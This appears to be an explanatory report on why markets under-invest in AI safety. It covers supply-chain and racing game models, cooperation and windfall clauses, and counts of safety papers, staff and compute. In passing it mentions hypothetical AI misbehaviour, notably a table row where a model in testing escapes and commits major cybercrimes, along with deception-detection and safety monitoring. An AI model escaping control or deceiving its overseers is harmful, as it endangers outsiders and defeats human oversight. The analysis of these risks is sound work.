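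Suppose that a new method for detecting deception in models would cost $50 million to develop and be worth $30 million to each of five developers, or $150 million in total. If the method is easy to copy, the developer that pays for it loses $20 million and the other four gain $30 million each. Keeping the method secret would not raise the developer's own gain above $30 million, and the other four companies' models would be less safe than they could have been. Selling the method might work if buyers could judge its worth without learning how to reproduce it.

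The problem is worse for exploratory research than for small improvements to established techniques. One established technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. It makes chatbots more pleasant to use as well as safer, and companies have refined it extensively. Searching for entirely new ways to build AI systems with provable safety guarantees has large upfront costs, may fail, and would help everyone if it succeeded. Trout expects companies to do too little of this exploratory work.

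The same incentive problem applies to tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a public benchmark as a public good, because it benefits regulators and customers as well as the organisation that paid for it. In the paper's model, the creator captures only a fraction of the benchmark's social value. As AI systems improve, the questions must get harder and the benchmark becomes more expensive to replace, but the creator's share stays the same. This may help explain why the tests a safety standard would depend on are so immature.

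### A model of who pays for safer AI

Many people use frontier models through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which several competing businesses build on one provider's AI. For example, travel agencies might use it to run customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

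The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to do for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

An agency's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents before any additional training, and β describes how quickly training reduces that extra cost. N is the effective amount of safety data, equal to k + (n + 1)^ρ, where k is the agency's data and n is the provider's. The provider's data are less relevant to travel bookings, so ρ is set between 0 and 1 to make them count for less. But the provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's training helps only itself.

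In the basic version, the provider bears none of the accident costs. It still has a reason to invest, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and the provider can charge them more for it, but it has to share that gain with them. Suppose that more training would cost the provider $10 million and raise the agencies' combined profits, before fees, by $16 million. If bargaining gives the provider half of the gain, it earns $8 million in extra fees and loses $2 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for it, but each bargains separately, after the provider has decided.

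Tsoy finds that whenever the agencies still do some safety training of their own, the provider does less than would maximise the industry's total profit. If the provider does so much that the agencies do none, it may do more or less than that amount. A provider with more customers invests more, because the same training earns it fees from all of them. It also invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges per token (a short piece of text), since per-token fees make each sale more expensive and discourage use.

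Competition, however, gives each agency a reason to spend more on safety. An agency that reduces its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Tsoy's formulas imply that with three agencies whose services have a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, for every dollar an agency gains by cutting its own accident costs, its two rivals together lose about 57 cents, so the industry gains only about 43 cents. Each agency considers only its own gain, so the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit. But competition also reduces their profits, and adding more agencies reduces the amount each is willing to invest.

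This result concerns industry profit, which leaves out everyone except the companies, so it doesn't show that competitive markets produce too much safety. Tsoy's broader measure, market welfare, adds the benefits to consumers but still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to them. When an appendix includes that harm, the best level of investment may be higher or lower, depending on how much of the harm training can prevent.

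Tsoy's analysis is purely theoretical and covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. It assumes that the agencies are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business. It also assumes that the provider bears no accident costs, but if a regulator moved some of the agencies' existing costs to the provider, the provider would raise its fees and investment would stay the same. This result doesn't extend to harm to outsiders that nobody in the chain pays for, because no fee reflects that harm.

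### What the market does reward

The case that markets already make developers careful is fairly strong. Much of what people call safety is also product quality. Trout argues that a company that stopped its models from making things up would gain a large advantage, because unreliability slows the use of AI in high-stakes work such as finance. In his review of the economics of product accidents, he finds that reputation can often make up for customers' ignorance of a product's risks. When products are close substitutes, firms may even spend more on safety than is efficient to win each other's customers.

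Customers can also make a developer care about harm to outsiders. A business that uses a model might worry that the output copies protected work and that the copyright owner will sue. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe responded by promising to defend business customers against copyright claims or pay their legal bills. These promises give the developers a reason to prevent copying, even if they have never dealt with the copyright owner.

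Staff have power too, since skilled researchers are hard to replace and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. This shows that staff can force a company to act, but not that they will do so for the sake of safety.

Investors have a great deal to lose from a disaster. In March 2025 they valued OpenAI at $300 billion, although its revenue for the previous year was $3.7 billion. Most of that value depended on future profits, which a major accident could wipe out. Trout warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant, could devastate the whole sector. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose profits would both end permanently after a disaster. When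 the firms are level and their AI is not too far ahead of what is safe, both pause, even without government involvement or concern for anyone else.

This could change the answer in the $5 trillion example, because a company worth more than $2 trillion would buy the safeguard purely to protect itself. Trout put the market values of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the low trillions in 2025. The fear of ruin may therefore make the most valuable companies much more careful about accidents that would destroy them.

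But the risk of bankruptcy can also make a firm less careful. Trout discusses work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who distinguish firms that might go bankrupt because of an accident from firms that might go bankrupt because they earn too little. The first kind may take more care than is efficient, while the second takes less because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. A start-up that loses billions of dollars a year and needs new funding may be more like the second kind. A company that expects a government rescue has less reason to fear bankruptcy.

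AI developers also share a reputation, which weakens each one's incentive to invest in safety. If an accident at one developer would destroy $400 billion of its own value and $600 billion of other developers' value, that developer has a financial reason to protect only its own $400 billion. A careless company can also benefit from the good reputation that careful companies have earned.

Trout's distinction between customers and outsiders, together with the size and frequency of accidents, helps show where these pressures work. The examples in the table are his.

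| Example | Who suffers | Pressure on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a user bad advice, with minor harm | Customer | Strong, because users notice and can switch |
| A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a company's core systems | Customer | Fairly strong afterwards, but the buyer may not foresee the risk |
| A model reproduces copyrighted material | Outsider | Moderate, because the owner can identify the copy and sue |
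| A model in testing escapes and commits major cybercrimes | Outsider | Mainly fear of ruin, if anyone can trace the crimes |

Market pressure works best on harms that are frequent, visible and traceable to a product. It is weakest for rare accidents, because customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one by its record. If one developer had a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another had a 0.05% chance, the first would have a 99.0% chance of a clean record after ten years and the second a 99.5% chance. Customers would need some reason other than the developers' records to pay more for the second one's product.

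The pressure is even weaker when harm is delayed, because the managers who save money by skipping a precaution may have left before the harm appears. There may be no pressure at all when harm is spread across many people. If a product costs each of ten million people $20, the total is $200 million, but few of them would bother to sue. Trout's own example of this kind of harm is the way companies collect and use data, which most users probably don't know much about.

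A survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Trout, offers some evidence that experts see the same pattern. In it, 70% said that safety research should have more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI, about as many wanted more priority overall, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that companies especially neglect catastrophic risks. The change in wording is weak evidence for this, and the survey measured opinions rather than spending, but the result is what we would expect if customers were already pushing developers to fix everyday problems.

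## How does competition change what a firm spends on safety?

A developer with no rivals only has to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, but one with rivals also has to consider who gets ahead while it is being careful. Competition doesn't always make firms careless. In Tsoy's model, competition for customers led travel agencies to spend more on safety. The worry about frontier AI is a race to be first, in which the winner gains a great deal and customers can't see which precautions the firms have skipped.

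### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms are racing for a prize worth 100, and an accident would leave both with nothing. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the chance of an accident is 2%, so each expects 0.98 × 50 = 49. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of an accident rises to 10%. The firm that rushes expects 0.9 × 80 = 72, and its rival expects 0.9 × 20 = 18. If both rush, each again wins half the time, but the chance of an accident is 18%, so each expects 0.82 × 50 = 41.

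| Payoffs (A, B) | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 49, 49 | 18, 72 |
| A rushes | 72, 18 | 41, 41 |

A firm gains 23 by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush, and each ends up with 41 instead of the 49 it would get if neither rushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. It arises even though neither firm has misjudged the risk and both would lose everything in an accident.

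Suppose an accident also costs each firm an amount D through lawsuits, fines or damage to its other businesses. Rushing raises the chance of an accident by eight percentage points whatever the rival does, so it adds 0.08D to the firm's expected costs. Being careful becomes the better reply when 0.08D is more than 23, so D must be more than 287.5.

That is nearly three times the prize, and a start-up whose value is mostly its prospect of winning could not pay it, so the judgment-proof problem arises again. A fine of slightly more than 23 for rushing, charged whether or not there was an accident, would work just as well and more firms could afford it, but someone would have to be able to tell when a firm was rushing.

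### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let teams choose any level of caution. Their model has four variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI, if it wins, does not cause a disaster.
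- e is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and the risk of disaster depends only on that team's safety level.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. Only the winner's safety matters, so adding teams makes each one less careful because it is less likely to win.

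If every team knows every capability, safety depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can catch up by choosing s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, instead of the (1 − e)s it gets if the leader wins, where e is enmity. Catching up isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is big enough. With enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

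The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk levels mean little because they depend heavily on μ, but the direction of the effects is more informative. More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams nearly always do. More teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the weak teams take the biggest risks and are less likely to win against a large field. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

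Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, total ignorance of the teams' progress is never more dangerous than the alternatives. This seems to count against making developers reveal their progress, but each team in the model moves only once, so none can use the information to respond to a rival that has started cutting corners.

### When enforcing safety does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between firms using evolutionary game theory, in which firms copy whichever strategy earns the most. The race has many rounds, each with a small income, and a large prize at the end. A safe firm pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm pays nothing and moves at a faster speed s, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything. If a regulator catches an unsafe firm in any round, the firm earns nothing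 for that round.

When the prize is large and close, two thresholds matter. Two unsafe firms reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Firms as a group therefore do better by being safe when p > 1 − 1/s. However, an unsafe firm that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only when p > 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%, which creates three zones:

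- If the chance of a setback is above 78%, firms are careful without being told to be.
- Between 33% and 78%, they face a dilemma. At 60%, for example, two unsafe firms earn only 60% of what two safe firms would, yet unsafe behaviour spreads.
- Below 33%, cutting corners is better for the firms as a group. At 20%, two unsafe firms earn 1.2 times what two safe ones would, so a rule that enforced safety would cost them a sixth of their earnings.

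Han and colleagues call the last of these the innovation zone and argue that regulation there would lower social welfare, which they measure as the average payoff to the racers. They do consider setbacks that hurt other racers, and find that the zones stay the same in a short race, but they leave out effects on everyone else. Suppose two safe firms would earn 100 each and two unsafe ones 120 each, with each unsafe firm facing a 20% chance of a setback. If each setback also did more than 100 of harm to outsiders, the expected harm would outweigh the firms' extra earnings. For frontier AI, where much of the worst harm would fall on outsiders, the innovation zone is probably smaller than the model suggests.

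The dilemma zone grows as more teams join, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the careful ones. If the prize is far away, routine income matters more than the prize, and safe firms usually do better. The dilemma is then that firms may be more careful than is good for them as a group.

Two follow-up papers look for ways to enforce safety without suppressing useful work. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe firms that can slow down unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting misconduct, or speed up other safe firms by sharing knowledge and staff. Either choice slows the firm that makes it. Punishment could over-regulate when risks were low, but rewards did not have this problem. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes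 a sanction that applies only to firms that have voluntarily committed to safety. It greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone without affecting the innovation zone. California can similarly fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, but a developer can protect itself by promising less.

### When competitors hold back

A race does not have to end with everyone rushing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, list five conditions that make it easier for competitors to cooperate on safety. The payoffs in the two-firm game correspond to four of them:

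- Shared upside: the firms gain a lot if both are careful (49 each).
- Shared downside: they lose a lot if both rush (41 each, so not much worse).
- Low exposure: a firm loses little if it is careful and its rival rushes (it falls from 49 to 18).
- Low advantage: a firm gains little by rushing past a careful rival (it rises from 49 to 72).

The remaining condition is trust that the other firm will be careful too. Trust makes no difference in the original game, because rushing earns a firm more even when its rival is certain to be careful. It starts to matter when rushing has a smaller advantage. Suppose customers punished a firm for rushing past a careful rival, so it earned 45 instead of 72. A firm would then be careful if it was more than 85% sure that its rival would be too. If a careful firm also kept 30 instead of 18 when its rival rushed, that threshold would fall to 73%.

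Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to improve these conditions: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding firms that keep to higher standards. They also say they don't really believe companies care only about profit, and warn that treating companies as if they did could make it true.

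Repeated play can also support cooperation. Suppose the two firms play the game many times, an accident ruins only the current round, and a careful firm switches permanently to rushing once it sees its rival rush. A firm that rushes first gains 23 in that round and loses 8 in every later one, so after three more rounds it has lost more than it gained. If its rival takes two rounds to notice, the gain doubles to 46 and the losses take six more rounds to exceed it. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when firms can see what their rivals are doing.

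*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, develops this idea. Each of two firms chooses its speed at every moment, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed. Danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β the rate at which its rival's capability reduces them, and λ the average danger of racing. The result depends on how λ compares with two cutoffs:

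- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), two level firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, the firms may settle into racing or into pacing, in which they go no faster than safety knowledge allows.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't.

In one of the paper's examples, λ is 0.9, which falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so either outcome is possible. Firms that are level would each get a payoff of 0.40 from pacing and about 0.34 from racing. But a leader that slowed down temporarily while its rival kept racing would end up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. In this middle range, firms will slow down without a fine, but only if they have reason to believe that their rivals will too.

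In the low-danger range, firms race because the risk to their own profits is small. In the model, a disaster destroys only those profits, so a risk that firms find acceptable could still be far too high for everyone else. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because it lowers both cutoffs relative to the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model. In the middle range, pacing can then break down if the delay between progress and deployment is too long, because the firm can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview shows that such delays exist. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal research could shorten them.

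Fudenberg and Koh's model supports transparency, while the Armstrong model seems to support the opposite. The results differ because firms can respond to one another in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Armstrong's. If one decisive system ended the competition, a leader who knew that a rival was close behind could become reckless. Developers currently release models repeatedly and can change course between releases, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting and strengthens the case for transparency.

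### How much of the race comes from the prize?

Firms in a race have two reasons to go too fast. They want to win, and they bear only part of the danger their speed creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the two separately. Gan's model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger but also prolongs exposure to it.

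Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative danger. With N labs, a racing lab accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is Nr and not r because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger it adds. The second term is the pull of the prize. If one rule set the same pace for everyone, nobody could get ahead and all the labs' losses would count, so the condition would be just V ≥ r.

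Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. Under a common rule, a 0.25% reduction in danger would then be enough to justify another month of delay. Racing labs that cared about speed but had no prize to compete for would require a 0.75% reduction, and with the prize they require about 8.3%.

| Three labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
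|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate decisions, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But if each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same prize.

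These figures are less informative than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on research. The prize accounts for whatever the other terms don't, so its large share partly results from how Gan set up the model, as the paper acknowledges. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the prize's average share falls to 44%. The model also assumes that safety research is productive. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't require it.

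The common rule maximises the labs' own value, so it is not socially ideal either. It leaves out what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. The version that allows at most a year's delay is easier to imagine in practice, but it still leaves a 47% risk.

Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which doesn't limit speed, so labs would gain as much as before from going faster. The accord's audits might still lead companies to put more effort into safety, so Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety research from 5% to 25%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but labs respond by raising the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. This is a reason to doubt that audits alone would slow a race, though the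 model doesn't cover how well the audits would detect problems.

One company's restraint achieves little in this model. If a single lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would still be 57%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about restraint. It models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, the model implies that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. Gan's equations suggest that the response depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, if one slows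 slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has at stake anyway, and speed up if it is worth less.

The two papers' results are closer on the effect of the number of firms. In Gan's paper, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that an industry has a fixed pool of resources and find that dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off when AGI arrives.

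In a made-up example, five firms compete for a prize of 100, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 300. Each expects 0.7 × 20 = 14 from the prize and a loss of 90 from the catastrophe, or −76 overall. If one firm dropped out, the risk might fall only to 28%, and that firm would expect −84. Each firm is therefore better off racing, although all five would prefer that nobody did. This may be why some executives warn about the technology while building it, and ask for rules that would bind their competitors as well as themselves.

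In the same model, whether restricting computing power makes the race safer depends on the number of firms. When there are few, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Above the critical number, the effect reverses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore think industry consolidation and a cautious public project could help, but only in some circumstances.

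Gan finds that competitive pressure would also disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Real open-source releases are delayed and leave out private research. They also help foreign rivals, which the model omits.

### How well do the assumptions fit?

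These models mostly assume that the winner gets a large share of the prize, that being careful slows a firm down, and that an accident hurts every firm. Each assumption fits part of the industry.

The winner's share strongly affects how careful firms are. In the two-firm game, being careful becomes the better reply if the loser gets at least 43 of the 100. In Gan's model, halving κ makes a head start half as decisive and lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. Armstrong's result also depends on how much teams mind losing, and Han's short race requires a prize far larger than ordinary income. Fudenberg and Koh's model is an exception, because firms still race when the danger is low even though profits change gradually with capability.

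*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, could make a race safer. Suppose that two teams in the Armstrong model know each other's capabilities and have enmity of 1. Each pledges half of the prize to causes, and values the donated money at 80% of what it would be worth if kept. Their effective enmity falls to 0.56, and the risk of disaster drops from 67% to 45%. Firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. However, a winner with enormous profits might be powerful enough to break its promise.

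The present market, with several close competitors, does not look like winner-takes-all. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that AI may be a race with no finishing line. But a leader can secure scarce chips and researchers, and AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Firms' beliefs about the prize may matter more than the prize itself. If executives believe that whichever company automates research first will win everything, they will behave as the models predict even if that belief is wrong.

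Experiments give some support to the idea that competition leads people to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players in a simple two-player race to develop less safely. It also cites earlier contests in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when more of the prize went to the winner. This behaviour resembles that of the weak teams in the Armstrong model. The size of the effect may be different for companies, because they have boards, lawyers and more time to think than participants in an experiment.

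The assumption that safety slows development fits some precautions much better than others. Pausing a training run or holding back a model for more tests causes delay directly, but safety research may cause very little. In Gan's calibration, moving 5% of a lab's computing power from capability research to safety research would double its safety effort and delay the end of takeoff by only about 0.6 months. If the computing power came from customer services instead, there would be no delay. Racing therefore helps explain why a company might refuse to pause, but it is a weaker explanation for neglecting safety research or failing to appoint someone responsible for risk.

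When an accident would harm every firm, each firm can ignore the losses it imposes on its rivals, but all of them have a reason to want a slower race. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models rivalry between the United States and China and finds that ruin shared by both sides does not affect the decision to race, whereas a large enough private liability makes waiting worthwhile.

Suppose instead that an accident in the two-firm game ruined only the firm that caused it, and the other firm took the prize. Two firms that rushed would each expect about 50, the same as two careful firms, because one of them would almost always survive to take the prize. They would have little reason to agree to slow down, even though outsiders would face many more accidents. A catastrophe that destroyed or closed down the whole industry would fit the version where an accident ruins both firms. A serious but limited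 accident might fit either version, depending on whether customers lost faith in AI or moved to a competitor.

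## How much goes into safety research, and what do researchers gain by doing it?

No leading developer publishes its total spending on safety. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, can split some developers' spending into computing power for research, other computing power, staff and everything else, but it has no separate category for safety. Outsiders therefore estimate the effort that goes into safety research mainly by counting papers, employees and job adverts.

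### Papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. It defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,300. Older descriptions of the field are now out of date, including ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used data up to 2023.

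Counting conference papers gives a student's project the same weight as a study that needed thousands of chips, and it leaves out reports that companies and non-profits post on their own websites. 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, so much of the growth may be in research on questions that a program can score.

Companies seem to devote a larger share of their papers to safety than universities do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI concerned safety or reliability (20%), against 438 of 3,140 academic ones (14%). These shares are higher than Silva's partly because they include reliability. The corporate work was mostly about alignment and testing, with little on risks after deployment. The 20% figure probably overstates how much of companies' research effort goes into safety, because a company has a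 commercial reason to keep a better training method secret and less reason to hide a safety result.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) classified the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety had risen at OpenAI and fallen steadily at Anthropic. Anthropic's priorities may have changed, or its product teams may just have started to publish more.

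### Staff

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and its team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not say how large they were. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

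The best-known outside estimate comes from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4%. The summary adds that other reports put about 200 of these staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat warns that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could cover several different jobs. The percentage also depends on the denominator. If only a quarter of the 11,000 did research of any kind, the same 373 people would be equivalent to 14% of the researchers.

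Job adverts are partial evidence of where companies are growing. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions in March 2026 and 28% of OpenAI's, while research roles made up 12% and 7%, respectively. They did not count safety roles separately, and one advert may lead to many hires or none.

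Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort because AI agents now do part of the work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. A small safety team with a lot of computing power may now get more done than a large team with little.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

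In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It also promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", to be used over four years. Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* described the promise more broadly, as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources.

For a fast-growing company, these are very different promises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power triples every year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 would be 2.2% of its total in mid-2025.

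The team apparently did not get even that much. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for computing power beyond its budget. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a second-hand summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's allocation at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

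OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research had no yearly schedule, and no outsider could check the allocation or penalise the company for missing it. A usable promise would have specified whether the share was of all computing power or only of what goes to research, what period it covered, and who would inspect the records.

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed another figure of about 20%, this one for the cost of running a safeguard rather than researching better ones. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a system that monitors training and testing for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI did not say how much of its computing that is. If the system covered a tenth of the total, monitoring would add about 2% to OpenAI's computing bill. OpenAI says it won't pass the expense on to customers.

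### A third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to commit much more to safety and ethical use, at least a third of their AI research and development budgets. Epoch AI cites reporting that Anthropic expected to spend about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. A third of the training cost alone would be nearly $1.4 billion.

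The article makes a good case that several safety problems need much more work, but it doesn't base the fraction on an estimate of what the extra money would buy. It is best read as a call for safety to become a major part of the budget. A binding quota would need a definition of safety research that companies couldn't stretch to cover other work.

Public and charitable programmes are small by comparison, and no reliable worldwide total exists. Britain's AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with £15 million in July 2025. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications for about $40 million in technical safety grants. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $110 million a day. The two programmes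 together total less than one day of that spending, though much of Anthropic's computing serves customers.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that grew out of OpenAI's original charity, could change how much money goes into safety research. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the foundation had committed $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience", and would invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. OpenAI did not say how much would go to each area, so the amount for safety research could be large or small.

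### What counts as safety work?

Some safety work also improves products, so a company can count it as either safety or product research. Suppose a developer has a research budget of $1 billion. It spends $30 million on long-term alignment research, $70 million on filters and dangerous-capability tests, and $200 million on making its models follow instructions and stop inventing facts. Its safety share is 3%, 10% or 30%, depending on which of these it counts as safety. If a rule required it to spend a third of the budget on safety, the cheapest way to comply would be to use the widest definition and relabel a little more of its other research as safety.

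A narrower definition would count only work that the company would not have done anyway to sell more. That would exclude most of the $200 million, but also some work that prevents serious harm, and only the company knows what it would have done. The Future of Life Institute's survey uses a more practical division between immediate product safety and forward-looking research, such as working out how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

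Others think the usual definition of safety research is already too narrow. Silva counted discrimination and loss of privacy under ethics rather than safety. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms. Silva argues that such definitions determine whose harm counts as a catastrophe. A funder that cares about all serious harm from AI should therefore look at both safety and ethics research.

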